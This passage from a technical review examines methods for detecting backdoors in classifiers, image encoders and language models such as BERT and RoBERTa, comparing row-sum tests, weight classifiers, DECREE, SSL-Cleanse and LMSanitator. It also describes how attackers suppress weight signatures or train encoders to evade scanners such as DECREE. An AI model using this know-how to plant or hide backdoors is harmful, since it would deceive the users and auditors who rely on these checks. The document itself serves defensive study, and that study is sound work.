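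Suppose a ten-class head has row sums 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0 and 6.0. The gap between the two largest is 2.0 and the full range is 2.9, so $Q = 2.0/2.9 = 0.69$. This exceeds 0.466, the 95% critical value for ten numbers, so the test flags the model and identifies the last class as the likely target. If the largest sum were 4.5, $Q$ would be $0.5/1.4 = 0.36$ and the model would pass. The critical value depends on the number of classes, unlike Neural Cleanse's fixed threshold of 2.

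The test is designed to detect exactly one outlier. If an attacker planted two backdoors with different target classes, both rows could be outliers with similar values, and the small gap between them would lower $Q$. In the example, changing 4.0 to 5.8 lowers $Q$ to $0.2/2.9 = 0.07$. The test also cannot work with two classes, because the gap then equals the range and $Q$ is always 1.

### Results on convolutional networks

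Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. The classifiers were convolutional networks from seven families. The attacks poisoned between 2% and 50% of the training data, and the triggers were either small coloured polygons or Instagram filters applied to the whole image. The table shows the trade-off at different thresholds for $Q$.

| Trigger | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
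|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Polygon | 3.8% | 2% |
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |
| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 24.3% | 9.3% |

The paper's headline claim of 98% detection with under 4% false positives matches only the results for polygon triggers. For filters, the text gives a miss rate of 2% at 9% false positives, but the table gives 16.3%. The table is more believable because its other filter entries follow the same trend.

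Even at the accuracy of the polygon result, a user would get many false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 downloaded models, 20 of them with backdoors, about 20 alarms would be correct and 37 would be false.

On traffic signs, the method separated 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones without error. The triggers ranged from 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels, and the poisoning rates from 10% to 50%. The target's row stood out both when the target class had 210 clean training images and when it had 2,250. Fields and colleagues compared the two because poisoning adds examples to the target class, so a large row sum might only reflect a common label.

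The method failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The attack raised the target's average weight, but that average had started unusually low, so the increase did not make it an outlier. A comparison with a clean version of the same network revealed the change.

Heavier poisoning tended to give higher values of $Q$, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. The earlier attack on CIFAR-10 poisoned only 0.1% of the data, far below the range of these tests.

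An attacker can also suppress the signature. Fields and colleagues trained backdoored traffic-sign models with a penalty on the gap between the target row's average weight and the overall average. With enough weight on the penalty, the target's row no longer stood out. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty left many of the target row's weights at nearly the same small negative value, which was easy to see in a plot. This method requires control of the training loss, which an attacker who only contributes poisoned examples doesn't have.

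### Whether the signature appears on a frozen encoder

A poisoned linear probe has its whole backdoor in the head, so the signature there might be stronger than in a fully trained network. One of the speech-recognition results supports this. The attack retrained only the layers after a chosen point, and the target's average weight rose almost twice as much when that point was later in the network. However, the attack's trigger was designed to activate particular neurons strongly, so $\delta$ probably had large positive entries.

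With an ordinary patch, the signature may be weak even where all features are non-negative. Training adds positive multiples of $z + \delta$ to the target's row for poisoned images and negative multiples of $z$ for clean images of other classes. Much of the $z$ part cancels, leaving mainly a multiple of $\delta$, so the row's sum rises clearly only if the entries of $\delta$ have a positive sum. An encoder trained together with the head can develop features that activate on the trigger, but a frozen encoder cannot, and a small patch may raise some of its features and lower others.

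ResNet encoders meet the non-negativity condition because they end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, followed by averaging. Vision transformers such as MAE usually end in layer normalisation instead. It takes a vector $u$, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$z_j = \frac{u_j - \mathrm{mean}(u)}{\mathrm{std}(u)}$$

The features then add up to exactly zero, and typically about half of them are negative. By the formula above, no training example, clean or poisoned, would change any row's sum under plain gradient descent. Most real layers also apply a learned scale and shift to each feature, so the cancellation isn't exact, but there is no longer any general reason to expect poisoned examples to push the sum upwards. This is an inference from the mathematics, and nobody appears to have published a row-sum test on poisoned linear probes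 over a masked-image encoder.

The closest direct test used models of program code. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, froze four pre-trained transformers and trained only the classifier, with 2% to 5% of the examples poisoned. The classifiers labeled code as safe or vulnerable, and the backdoor made them label vulnerable code as safe if it contained a renamed variable. The attacks succeeded 61% to 74% of the time, but the target class's weights showed no visible shift. There was also no visible shift in 27 fully fine-tuned models, where most attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time.

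Hussain and colleagues suggest that the backdoor spreads over many parameters because these models are so large. That cannot explain the results for the frozen models, in which only the classifier changed. Signed features and weak attacks are more likely reasons. The frozen classifiers were only 54% to 57% accurate on a two-class task, so even a clean one probably labels much vulnerable code as safe. Hussain and colleagues don't report how often a clean one does this. Having only two classes also makes the comparison hard, because every training step changes the two rows of weights by equal and opposite amounts.

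The signature can be missing from convolutional networks too. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) re-examined it on CIFAR-10 models with different designs and triggers, and found that the target's weights were clearly higher in only some of them. In a ResNet18 with a blended trigger, the attack had mainly raised the target's bias, which a test on row sums ignores. In two other models, a long tail of negative weights pulled the target's distribution down.

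Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures of each row with the biases. It detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models, with a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model.

HTell, a later detector from the same group, tests the head by itself. As Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, describe it, the defender feeds random vectors into the head and checks whether one class wins unusually often. For non-negative features, HTell draws each entry uniformly between 0 and 1. The average score of class $i$ is then

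$$\mathbb{E}[w_i \cdot v + b_i] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_{ij} + b_i$$

where $v$ is the random vector and $b_i$ is the bias. This is the row sum again, with the bias included. For signed features, HTell draws the entries from a normal distribution around zero. The average score is then just $b_i$, and the scores vary in proportion to the length of the row, so a class with a large bias or a long row wins more often. This gives the detector something to measure when row sums are uninformative.

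HTell detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of over 700 clean ones. Both benchmarks include vision transformers, and HTell's also includes backdoors in self-supervised encoders. But the overall rates combine about 20 kinds of attack, so the detection rate for a lightly poisoned linear probe could be much lower.

The detector in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) multiplies each class's row of the head by the weights of the first few layers and counts the large values in the result. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector that eventually reaches the head, so an early layer that responds to the trigger can affect the prediction almost directly. The detector often found the backdoor's target class when the trigger warped the image, but less often when the trigger varied from image to image. With a frozen encoder, the early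 layers are the same in clean and poisoned classifiers, so any difference in the count must come from the head.

### Training a classifier on weights

The row-sum test relies on a theory of where the backdoor should appear. Other methods train a second classifier on examples of clean and backdoored models to tell them apart.

Singular values, one of the statistics these methods use, could be well suited to detecting a poisoned linear head. They measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of several independent directions. If the attack mainly adds multiples of $\delta$ to the rows, it changes the matrix along a single direction, which may produce one unusually large singular value. In *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, Hossain and Oates (2022) extract features with a related technique, independent vector analysis, and pass them to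 an ordinary classifier.

It is often unclear why such statistics work. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average weight norms of clean and backdoored TrojAI image classifiers overlapped almost completely, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger norms because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the norm of each layer separately was still right 64% of the time, so the norms did contain some information.

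Huster and colleagues also built a detector that uses the weights themselves. It treats each weight as a feature, keeps the 1,000 that best separate clean from backdoored training models, and fits a logistic regression to them. If all the models derive from one public model, the detector first subtracts that model's weights from theirs.

For models trained from random starting weights, the detector sorts the weights within each layer by size, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on vision transformers trained from scratch to classify traffic signs. It lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81 on vision transformers fine-tuned from a common source, because it discards the position of each weight.

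TrojAI tested weight analysis on many kinds of model. The table gives the results Reese and colleagues report for a method based on weight statistics, developed by a team that the final report labels ICSI.

| Round | Task | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
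| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In round 18, the cross-entropy was worse than 0.69, the value for always answering 50%. Round 13 was hard because the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and other properties. Huster and colleagues' logistic regression scored 0.52 in round 13, although it reached 0.89 to 1.00 in five other rounds. A method based on trigger inversion reached 0.93 in the same round.

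Weight analysis can still work when the type of trigger changes. Huster and colleagues trained their detector on small clothing classifiers with one type of trigger and tested it on classifiers with another type. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

None of these experiments closely matches a linear probe. NIST fine-tuned the vision and language models from pre-trained networks, and the reinforcement-learning models started from random weights. Huster and colleagues also leave out the final layer when models have different numbers of classes, because its size then varies. For a frozen encoder with a poisoned head, leaving it out would remove the only part that contains the backdoor.

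### The effect of model size

Reese and colleagues report that, for a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as models grew. They explain that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small one needs larger changes that are easier to notice. The difficulty of the main task also matters, because a network that needs most of its capacity for that task has little left for a backdoor.

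Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question-answering models, where their detector did better on ELECTRA and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa. But the models in these comparisons differ in more than size. Larger models supply more features to the detector, so it needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, and backdoors are easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

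For a linear probe on a trusted encoder, the size of the head should matter more than the size of the encoder. The head is small, but it may still have room for a backdoor. With ten classes and 4,096 features, there are thousands of directions in feature space that the ordinary task may hardly use, and one of them could carry the response to the trigger.

### Reference models and proof

Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 labelled reference models for each architecture. In TrojAI's round 9, they had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of their classifiers performed poorly. After they added models from the test set, the average AUC on the holdout models was 0.77.

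A high score also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Weight analysis gives only a probability, which makes it hard to confront a supplier or decide what to repair, whereas trigger inversion can produce a candidate trigger that anyone can test by adding it to fresh inputs. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to examine the suspicious ones.

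### Checking against a published encoder

A frozen public encoder makes two further checks possible. The first is to compare the supplied encoder's weights with the published copy. If every weight matches, any backdoor the supplier added to the weights must be in the head. This comparison catches a release-phase attack on a well-known encoder, but it doesn't cover the code that runs the model. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since legitimate fine-tuning or conversion to lower numerical precision also changes the weights.

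The second check is to train many reference heads, which takes little computation on a frozen encoder. Because the heads share an encoder, each column of $W$ corresponds to the same feature in every head, so the defender can compare heads weight by weight without sorting. Clean heads alone may be enough. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) models the distribution of weights in clean networks and looks for networks that do not fit it, so the defender does not need to guess the trigger.

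This comparison works best if the defender can reproduce the supplier's training. A head can look unusual because the supplier used different images, a different learning rate or stronger regularisation. To allow for such differences, the defender has to accept a wider range of heads as normal, and that range may include a lightly poisoned head. Even if the defender also trains backdoored reference heads, the detector may fail on a trigger unlike the ones used in those heads, as in round 13.

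A simpler option for a defender with enough clean labelled data is to replace the supplied head with one of the new ones. The reference heads are therefore most useful to an auditor who has to judge a supplier's model, or to a user whose own data would give a less accurate head.

Both checks fail if the published encoder already contains a backdoor. The supplied weights then match the published copy exactly, and the supplied head resembles the reference heads because all of them were fitted to the same altered features. Replacing the head doesn't help, because the backdoor is in the encoder.

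## Scanning the encoder instead of the classifier

Comparing a supplied head with reference heads works only if the encoder is clean. A scanner that examines the encoder alone could check this. It has to work without labels, because an encoder has no classes, and without knowing which downstream task the attacker was targeting. Scanning the encoder is sometimes the only option. When CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of several captions, there is no trained head for Neural Cleanse or ABS to examine.

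### How DECREE finds a trigger without labels

DECREE (Feng et al., 2023) relies on a side effect of attacks such as BadEncoder. These attacks give every image with the trigger nearly the same features as the attacker's reference image, so unrelated images with the trigger also have nearly the same features as each other. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the features of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images.

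| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

The clean and backdoored encoders behave much alike on ordinary images. Adding the trigger barely changes how similar the images' embeddings are in the clean encoder, but makes them almost identical in the backdoored one.

DECREE searches for a small patch that has this effect. Like Neural Cleanse, it adjusts a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ by gradient descent. At each step it adds the candidate to a batch of $N$ unlabelled images, runs them through the encoder $f$ and calculates their average similarity:

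$$S(m,\Delta) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(A(x_p,m,\Delta)),\, f(A(x_q,m,\Delta))\big)$$

Here $A(x,m,\Delta)$ is the image $x$ with the candidate trigger blended in. The search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(m,\Delta) > 0.99$$

The result is the smallest patch found that makes all the images look nearly the same to the encoder. DECREE divides the norm of its mask by the largest norm an input image can have. For pixel values between 0 and 1, and an image of height $H$ and width $W$, this normalised size is the average value of the mask:

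$$P = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

An opaque patch covering 5% of the image has a size of 0.05. DECREE flags the encoder if $P$ is below 0.1.

The formulas above differ from the original only in how they treat the mask. Feng and colleagues define the mask as the share of the original image that remains, but they minimise its norm, which taken literally would favour the largest possible trigger. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which reproduces DECREE with the same two thresholds, measures the replaced area instead.

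DECREE runs a single search and compares the result with a fixed threshold, so unlike the anomaly index, it doesn't depend on how much the classes vary. But the threshold works only if clean encoders reliably need a patch larger than a tenth of the image, whatever their architecture and training data.

### The test on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones, all of them ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers. Some were trained on images alone, from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The researchers made the others by fine-tuning one public copy of CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet. In two of the three kinds of attack, the attacker's target was a reference image. In the third, it was a set of captions containing a chosen word, such as "a blurry photo of the truck".

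| Encoder and target | Backdoored encoders detected | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only encoder, target image | 261 of 261 | 2 of 87 |
| CLIP, target image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, target captions | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |

The AUC over all 444 encoders was 0.998. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target captions contained the word "one". Feng and colleagues explain that several captions serve as targets at once, so the features of images with the trigger are less concentrated than when the target is a single image. They say a slightly higher threshold would have caught all three. But a user would need to know in advance that the attack was of this kind, and a higher threshold might flag more clean encoders of other types.

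Both false alarms were on 18-layer encoders trained on CIFAR-10. Two in 111 is a rate of 1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 6.4%. In the earlier example of 1,000 downloaded models, 20 of them with backdoors, DECREE would find nearly all 20 and wrongly flag about 18 clean ones, provided that the real backdoors resemble those in the test. Roughly half its alarms would then be correct, compared with 7% for the invented detector in that example.

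Feng and colleagues kept backdoored encoders only if the backdoor was strong. For image-target encoders, the attack had to succeed at least 99% of the time in the intended downstream classifier. Caption-target encoders had to score above 2.5 on a measure of backdoor strength. An attack that succeeds almost every time usually places the features of triggered images very close together, which is the property DECREE measures. The 99% detection rate therefore applies to strong backdoors of this type and may not hold for altered encoders in general.

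Within that type, DECREE worked well with different triggers. Feng and colleagues varied the usual 10 × 10 pixel square on 32 × 32 images and averaged the size of the recovered trigger over five encoders for each version. White squares gave 0.037 and 0.040 in opposite corners and 0.044 in the centre, and a square of random noise gave 0.016. Green and purple squares gave 0.082 and 0.081, much closer to the threshold. A 14 × 14 square covering 19% of the image gave only 0.049, apparently because the encoder learns to respond to part of the trigger. In backdoored encoders, the recovered mask also tended to be concentrated near the corner where the real trigger had been, while in clean encoders it spread across the whole image.

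The scan is fast because it needs only one search. On encoders for 32 × 32 images, DECREE took about 16 seconds for an 18-layer ResNet and 20 seconds for a 34-layer one. Neural Cleanse took 4.8 and 9.7 minutes, and ABS took 2.8 and 5.5 minutes. Both of these methods also needed a downstream classifier, which took more than an hour to train.

### Scanning without the encoder's training data

A downloaded encoder often comes without its training data. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) criticises earlier encoder defences for relying heavily on that data, but DECREE relies on it less than this criticism suggests. Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000 images from the encoder's training set. When they used only 50, the average size of the recovered trigger fell from 0.037 to 0.034.

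They also scanned CIFAR-10 encoders using images from STL10, and the clean and backdoored encoders remained clearly separated. This is a fairly easy test, since STL10 contains mostly the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. The CLIP results are stronger evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI has CLIP's original 400 million image–caption pairs. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the CLIP encoders on ImageNet before scanning them.

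The choice of images should matter less for DECREE than for a detector that scans classifiers. A strong BadEncoder-type backdoor affects any image with the trigger, so the defender doesn't need images of the target class. This solves the problem Feng and colleagues found when they scanned downstream classifiers whose tasks didn't include the attacker's chosen digit.

### Backdoors that do not make all features alike

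Feng and colleagues also tried three attacks outside their main test that poison the unlabelled training data. DECREE detected one that used a patch, with a recovered size of about 0.08. It missed Saha and colleagues' single-category poisoning attack and CTRL, whose trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image. The recovered size was about 0.23 for both missed attacks.

The first miss may not have mattered much, since the attack in that encoder succeeded less than 10% of the time. Feng and colleagues attribute the CTRL miss to its image-wide trigger, because they designed DECREE for patches. The size measure alone doesn't explain the miss. A mask with a value of 0.03 everywhere covers the whole image, but its normalised size is only 0.03, well below the threshold. The search would still have to find that faint pattern, and the pattern would have to make the encoder's outputs nearly identical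 for all the images.

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) points to this second requirement. In these attacks the trigger appears only on images of the target category during training, so adding it to other images doesn't consistently give them similar features. A classifier can still assign many of them to the target class, because their features only need to cross a decision boundary and don't have to be close to each other.

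Zheng and colleagues report that DECREE is about 50% accurate on such attacks. A detector that labels every encoder clean would also score 50% if half of them were backdoored.

### Clusters in place of classes

SSL-Cleanse is closer to Neural Cleanse than to DECREE. It groups the features of unlabelled images into clusters and treats each cluster as a class.

It first has to estimate how many clusters there are. For each candidate number $K$, it divides the images into $K$ groups and calculates a silhouette score for every image $i$:

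$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from the image's features to the others in its own cluster, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the image fits its cluster well. SSL-Cleanse averages the scores for each $K$, smooths the resulting curve and chooses the $K$ where the curve bends most sharply. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, the method chose 20 clusters without smoothing and 100 with it. Zheng and colleagues report that this change improved detection accuracy by 30%, to 80%.

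For each cluster, the detector then picks an image $x_i$ from the cluster and an image $x_j$ from outside it, and adjusts a trigger to reduce

$$-\cos\big(f(x_i),\, f(A(x_j,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda \sum m$$

The first term pulls the altered image towards the cluster, and the second keeps the trigger small. SSL-Cleanse runs a second search to cover image-wide triggers, penalising the overall strength of the change, $|m\cdot\Delta|$, instead of its area. It calculates separate anomaly indices for the triggers' sizes and strengths, and flags the encoder if one cluster's trigger is unusually small, with an index above 2.

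Zheng and colleagues tested 1,200 encoders, all 18-layer ResNets, using two datasets, three training methods and the two attacks that DECREE had missed. Each combination had 50 clean and 50 backdoored encoders. The table combines results from the three training methods.

| Attack | Dataset | Backdoored encoders detected | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category patch | CIFAR-10 | 99 of 150 | 14 of 150 |
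| Single-category patch | ImageNet-100 | 108 of 150 | 22 of 150 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 112 of 150 | 14 of 150 |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 131 of 150 | 24 of 150 |

Overall accuracy was 81.33%, with a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 12.3%. If 20 of 1,000 downloaded encoders had backdoors, the detector would find 15 of them and wrongly flag about 121 clean encoders, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct. The detector could help select encoders for closer inspection, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to reject one.

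These backdoors were also harder to find than the ones in DECREE's main test. The patch attack succeeded between 32% and 48% of the time, and CTRL between 36% and 82%. The 75% detection rate on these encoders therefore isn't directly comparable with DECREE's 99%, and is arguably a better result than it looks.

SSL-Cleanse flagged 9% of the clean CIFAR-10 encoders and 15% of the clean ImageNet-100 encoders as backdoored. As in the original Neural Cleanse tests, the false-positive rates are well below those expected if trigger sizes were normally distributed, even though SSL-Cleanse tests each cluster twice.

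SSL-Cleanse needs more data than DECREE. It used 10% of the training images, or about 12,700 for ImageNet-100, and took roughly 20 minutes. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the share to 5%, accuracy in one CIFAR-10 setting fell from 80% to 71%. The images don't need labels, but they must include pictures of the right kind of object, which form a cluster corresponding to the attacker's target. DECREE doesn't have this requirement.

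Scanning downstream classifiers worked poorly against these attacks. Zheng and colleagues trained six classifiers on encoders poisoned by the two methods and scanned them with Neural Cleanse and ABS. Each detector flagged only one, the same CIFAR-10 classifier built on an encoder with the patch backdoor, and both scores barely passed their thresholds (2.05 against 2 for Neural Cleanse and 0.89 against 0.88 for ABS).

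### Searching for an abnormal output in text encoders

DECREE doesn't cover text, where searching for trigger words is harder than searching for a patch. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by searching for the encoder's abnormal output rather than the words that cause it.

The backdoors they study make a language model produce a fixed vector, chosen by the attacker, whenever the trigger word appears. Attackers don't know the downstream task, so they usually plant several triggers with different vectors, hoping the victim's classification head will map at least one vector to a useful label. Wei and colleagues found that these backdoors faded under fine-tuning as the training set grew but persisted when the encoder stayed frozen.

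Wei and colleagues noticed two regularities in backdoored models. Inserting a trigger moves a sentence's features much further than inserting any other word, and it moves different sentences to almost the same point. LMSanitator looks for both effects. It inserts a short run of trainable embeddings $u$ at a random place in clean sentences and adjusts them to solve

$$\min_{u}\; -\lambda_D\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x\oplus u),\, f(x)\big)\Big] + \lambda_{div}\,\mathcal{L}_{div}(u)$$

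where MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors. The first term rewards a large change in the output. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{div}$, falls as the outputs for different sentences become more alike. An additional term pushes later searches away from vectors that earlier ones have already found.

The embeddings don't need to correspond to real words, which makes the search easier than the trigger inversion used in TrojAI. PICCOLO, the Purdue method that did so well in TrojAI, hardly ever converged on these backdoors. But this freedom also allows extreme embeddings, which can disturb a clean model, so LMSanitator discards a result if any value in $u$ lies outside the range of the model's own word embeddings or if the outputs are still too varied. It repeats the search 30 times from different starting points and flags the model if any result survives.

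Wei and colleagues tested it on 480 clean and 480 backdoored models, using four kinds of attack. The defender had 2,000 clean sentences.

| Language model | Backdoored models missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 5 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| BERT-large | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| RoBERTa-large | 27 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

Overall accuracy was 92.8%, with a detection rate of 91.7% and a false positive rate of 6.0%. As with DECREE, Wei and colleagues kept only the encoders on which the attack had fully succeeded.

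LMSanitator missed only three of the 240 models with backdoors from two of the four attacks, but 37 of the 240 with backdoors from the other two. Wei and colleagues suggest that the search converges less often on large models, and recommend more repetitions for large models and fewer for small ones. More repetitions reduce misses but increase false alarms, because each one is another chance to flag a clean model.

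To choose the detector's settings, Wei and colleagues trained five backdoored models for each architecture, all using one of the four attacks in the test. A user with a different architecture would have to repeat this step or risk different error rates.

A more realistic test used two backdoored models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face, a public hosting site. Each contained six of the attacker's vectors, and LMSanitator found 11 of the 12 after 1,000 searches. Finding all the vectors takes much longer than deciding whether a model is backdoored, which requires finding only one. *Patronus* (2025), a newer defence for language models, uses two to five rounds of search, compared with 25 to 100 for LMSanitator.

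### When the attacker knows about the scanner

Feng and colleagues also tested DECREE against an attacker who knows how it works and trains the encoder to keep the features of triggered images apart. They tried this attack at three strengths on CIFAR-10 encoders. Each row of the table averages results over ten encoders, and the first row shows the ordinary attack.

| Attack success rate (%) | Downstream accuracy (%) | Recovered size | Verdict |
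|---|---|---|---|
| 99.73 | 76.22 | 0.056 | Flagged |
| 93.60 | 72.95 | 0.084 | Flagged |
| 69.90 | 72.48 | 0.140 | Passed |
| 31.00 | 72.08 | 0.276 | Passed |

In the main text, Feng and colleagues describe the change from the first row to the third as a fall from 99.9% to 69.9%. They conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE and keep a high success rate, because the images' features cannot all match the reference image's and also differ from one another.

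The conflict is real, but the experiment probably overstates its severity. A backdoor that works 70% of the time is still dangerous. The rows are also widely spaced, and linear interpolation between the second and third crosses the threshold of 0.1 at a success rate of about 87%. Features also don't have to be nearly identical for a classifier to give them the same label. For example, a good head recognises trucks in ordinary photographs even though their features vary.

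Later attacks confirmed that evading detection need not lower an attack's success rate much. In 2024, Tao, Wang and colleagues reported in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* that their attack, DRUPE, evaded DECREE and that the similarity between triggered images was about a third of its level in earlier attacks. In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that, for their own attack, the recovered sizes in six settings were 0.15 to 0.39, all above the threshold, and the average success rate was 99.09%. In their tests, DRUPE's average success rate was 96.89%.

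For the attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), DECREE recovered sizes of 0.220 on CLIP and 0.498 on EVA, another large image encoder, so it judged both encoders clean. It also recovered sizes above 0.1 for every backdoor in *IPBA* (2025), which concerns federated training, and in *DSBA*.

At its standard threshold, DECREE misses a backdoored encoder whose size is above 0.1, but the size may still distinguish that encoder from clean ones. For example, if clean encoders of the same type always gave 0.5, a backdoored one at 0.15 would stand out. Telling whether the size is informative therefore requires the sizes for comparable clean encoders. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* describes its two results as close to those of the clean encoders, which suggests that moving the threshold would not have helped there.

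In the same experiment, DECREE correctly flagged the CLIP and EVA encoders altered by BadEncoder, so its success against that attack isn't limited to encoders that Feng and colleagues made themselves. Tao and colleagues also reproduced the effect, recovering a trigger with a norm of 13.55 from an encoder altered by BadEncoder and one with a norm of 168.82 from a clean encoder. DECREE is reliable for the attacks it was built to detect, but a pass is little evidence that an encoder is free of newer ones.

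### Newer defences judge inputs

Most newer defences against these attacks don't try to improve encoder scanning. *DeDe* (2024) trains a decoder to reverse the encoder's mapping and looks for inputs where this inversion fails. It aims to detect invisible triggers and backdoors hidden among ordinary features. *BackdoorIDS* examines each input as it arrives and needs no extra data or training, while *DEFUSE* needs no knowledge of the attack or the encoder's training data. All three test single inputs, so they don't assess an encoder before deployment.

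Detectors that judge inputs can also fail against the newer attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested Beatrix, an older detector of this kind, on CIFAR-10. It was 97.5% accurate on BadEncoder's inputs but 47.6% accurate on inputs from their own attack, which is no better than guessing because half the inputs contained a trigger.

The best model-level result for DRUPE is still the 60% detection rate in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, which scanned downstream classifiers instead of the encoder.

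### A poisoned head on a clean encoder

Encoder scanners cannot detect a downstream-phase attack on a frozen encoder. Suppose two classifiers use the same clean encoder $f$, one with an honest head $h$ and the other with a poisoned head $\tilde h$. DECREE's score depends only on $f$, so both classifiers get the same score, apart from randomness in the search. Over many such pairs, its AUC would be 0.5. DECREE would be correct to pass the encoder each time, but that result doesn't show whether the head is poisoned.

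A poisoned linear head only needs the features of triggered images to lie far enough in one direction for each competing class. The features can differ in every other direction, so they don't have to be nearly identical, which is what DECREE looks for.

About half the models in TrojAI's two rounds of sentiment classifiers had backdoors, but their language models were almost certainly untouched, so a perfect encoder scanner would have missed every backdoor. Defences that compare an input with its features have the same weakness, because a clean encoder accurately represents the whole image, including the trigger, and the error happens only in the head.

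A user who receives a complete classifier therefore has to check the encoder and, even if it passes, check or replace the head. If a user downloads only an encoder and trains the head on outside data, the scan does not show whether someone has poisoned the labels in that data.

With full fine-tuning, poisoned labels change the encoder too, so the user could take it out of the finished classifier and scan it. It is unclear whether DECREE would detect a backdoor there, because supervised training might draw triggered images towards the target class without making their features nearly identical. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested encoders trained this way.

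## Weak backdoors, class-specific backdoors and false alarms

Most checks on a classification head look for one class that differs from the rest. Trigger inversion looks for a class that the model will assign to inputs after an unusually small change to them, and weight analysis looks for a class with unusual parameters. How far the target class stands out depends on how strongly the model has learned the backdoor and on how many inputs the trigger affects. A class can also stand out in a clean model, which causes false alarms.

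### Why a weak backdoor is harder to find

Adding a trigger to an image $x$ gives an image $\tilde x$ with different features. Ignoring the biases, a linear head moves the image from its true class $y$ to the target class $t$ if

$$(w_t - w_y)\cdot\big[f(\tilde x) - f(x)\big] \;>\; (w_y - w_t)\cdot f(x)$$

The left side is the push from the trigger, and the right side is the true class's lead without it. If the lead is 6 points, a trigger that pushes by 8 changes the prediction, but one that pushes by 3 does not. With the weaker trigger, Neural Cleanse must find another 3 points elsewhere, perhaps by adding something that resembles the target class. The recovered mask then grows towards the size that clean classes need, and the anomaly index falls.

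Weight analysis depends on only part of this push, the change that poisoning made to the rows of $W$. If the encoder responds strongly to the trigger, a small change in the rows can produce a large push. A lightly poisoned linear probe can therefore have a high attack success rate but only a faint signal in its weights. Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack, which poisoned only 50 images, may be an example.

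Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, measured how Neural Cleanse performs when a network has learned its backdoor only weakly. (This is not the Jia of *BadEncoder*.) They considered a customer who pays a cloud provider to train a network and cannot see whether the provider follows instructions. A dishonest provider can plant a backdoor and control how strongly the network learns it. They trained small convolutional networks on labelled CIFAR-10 images, using a simple kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse was designed to find, and made ten backdoored models at each backdoor strength.

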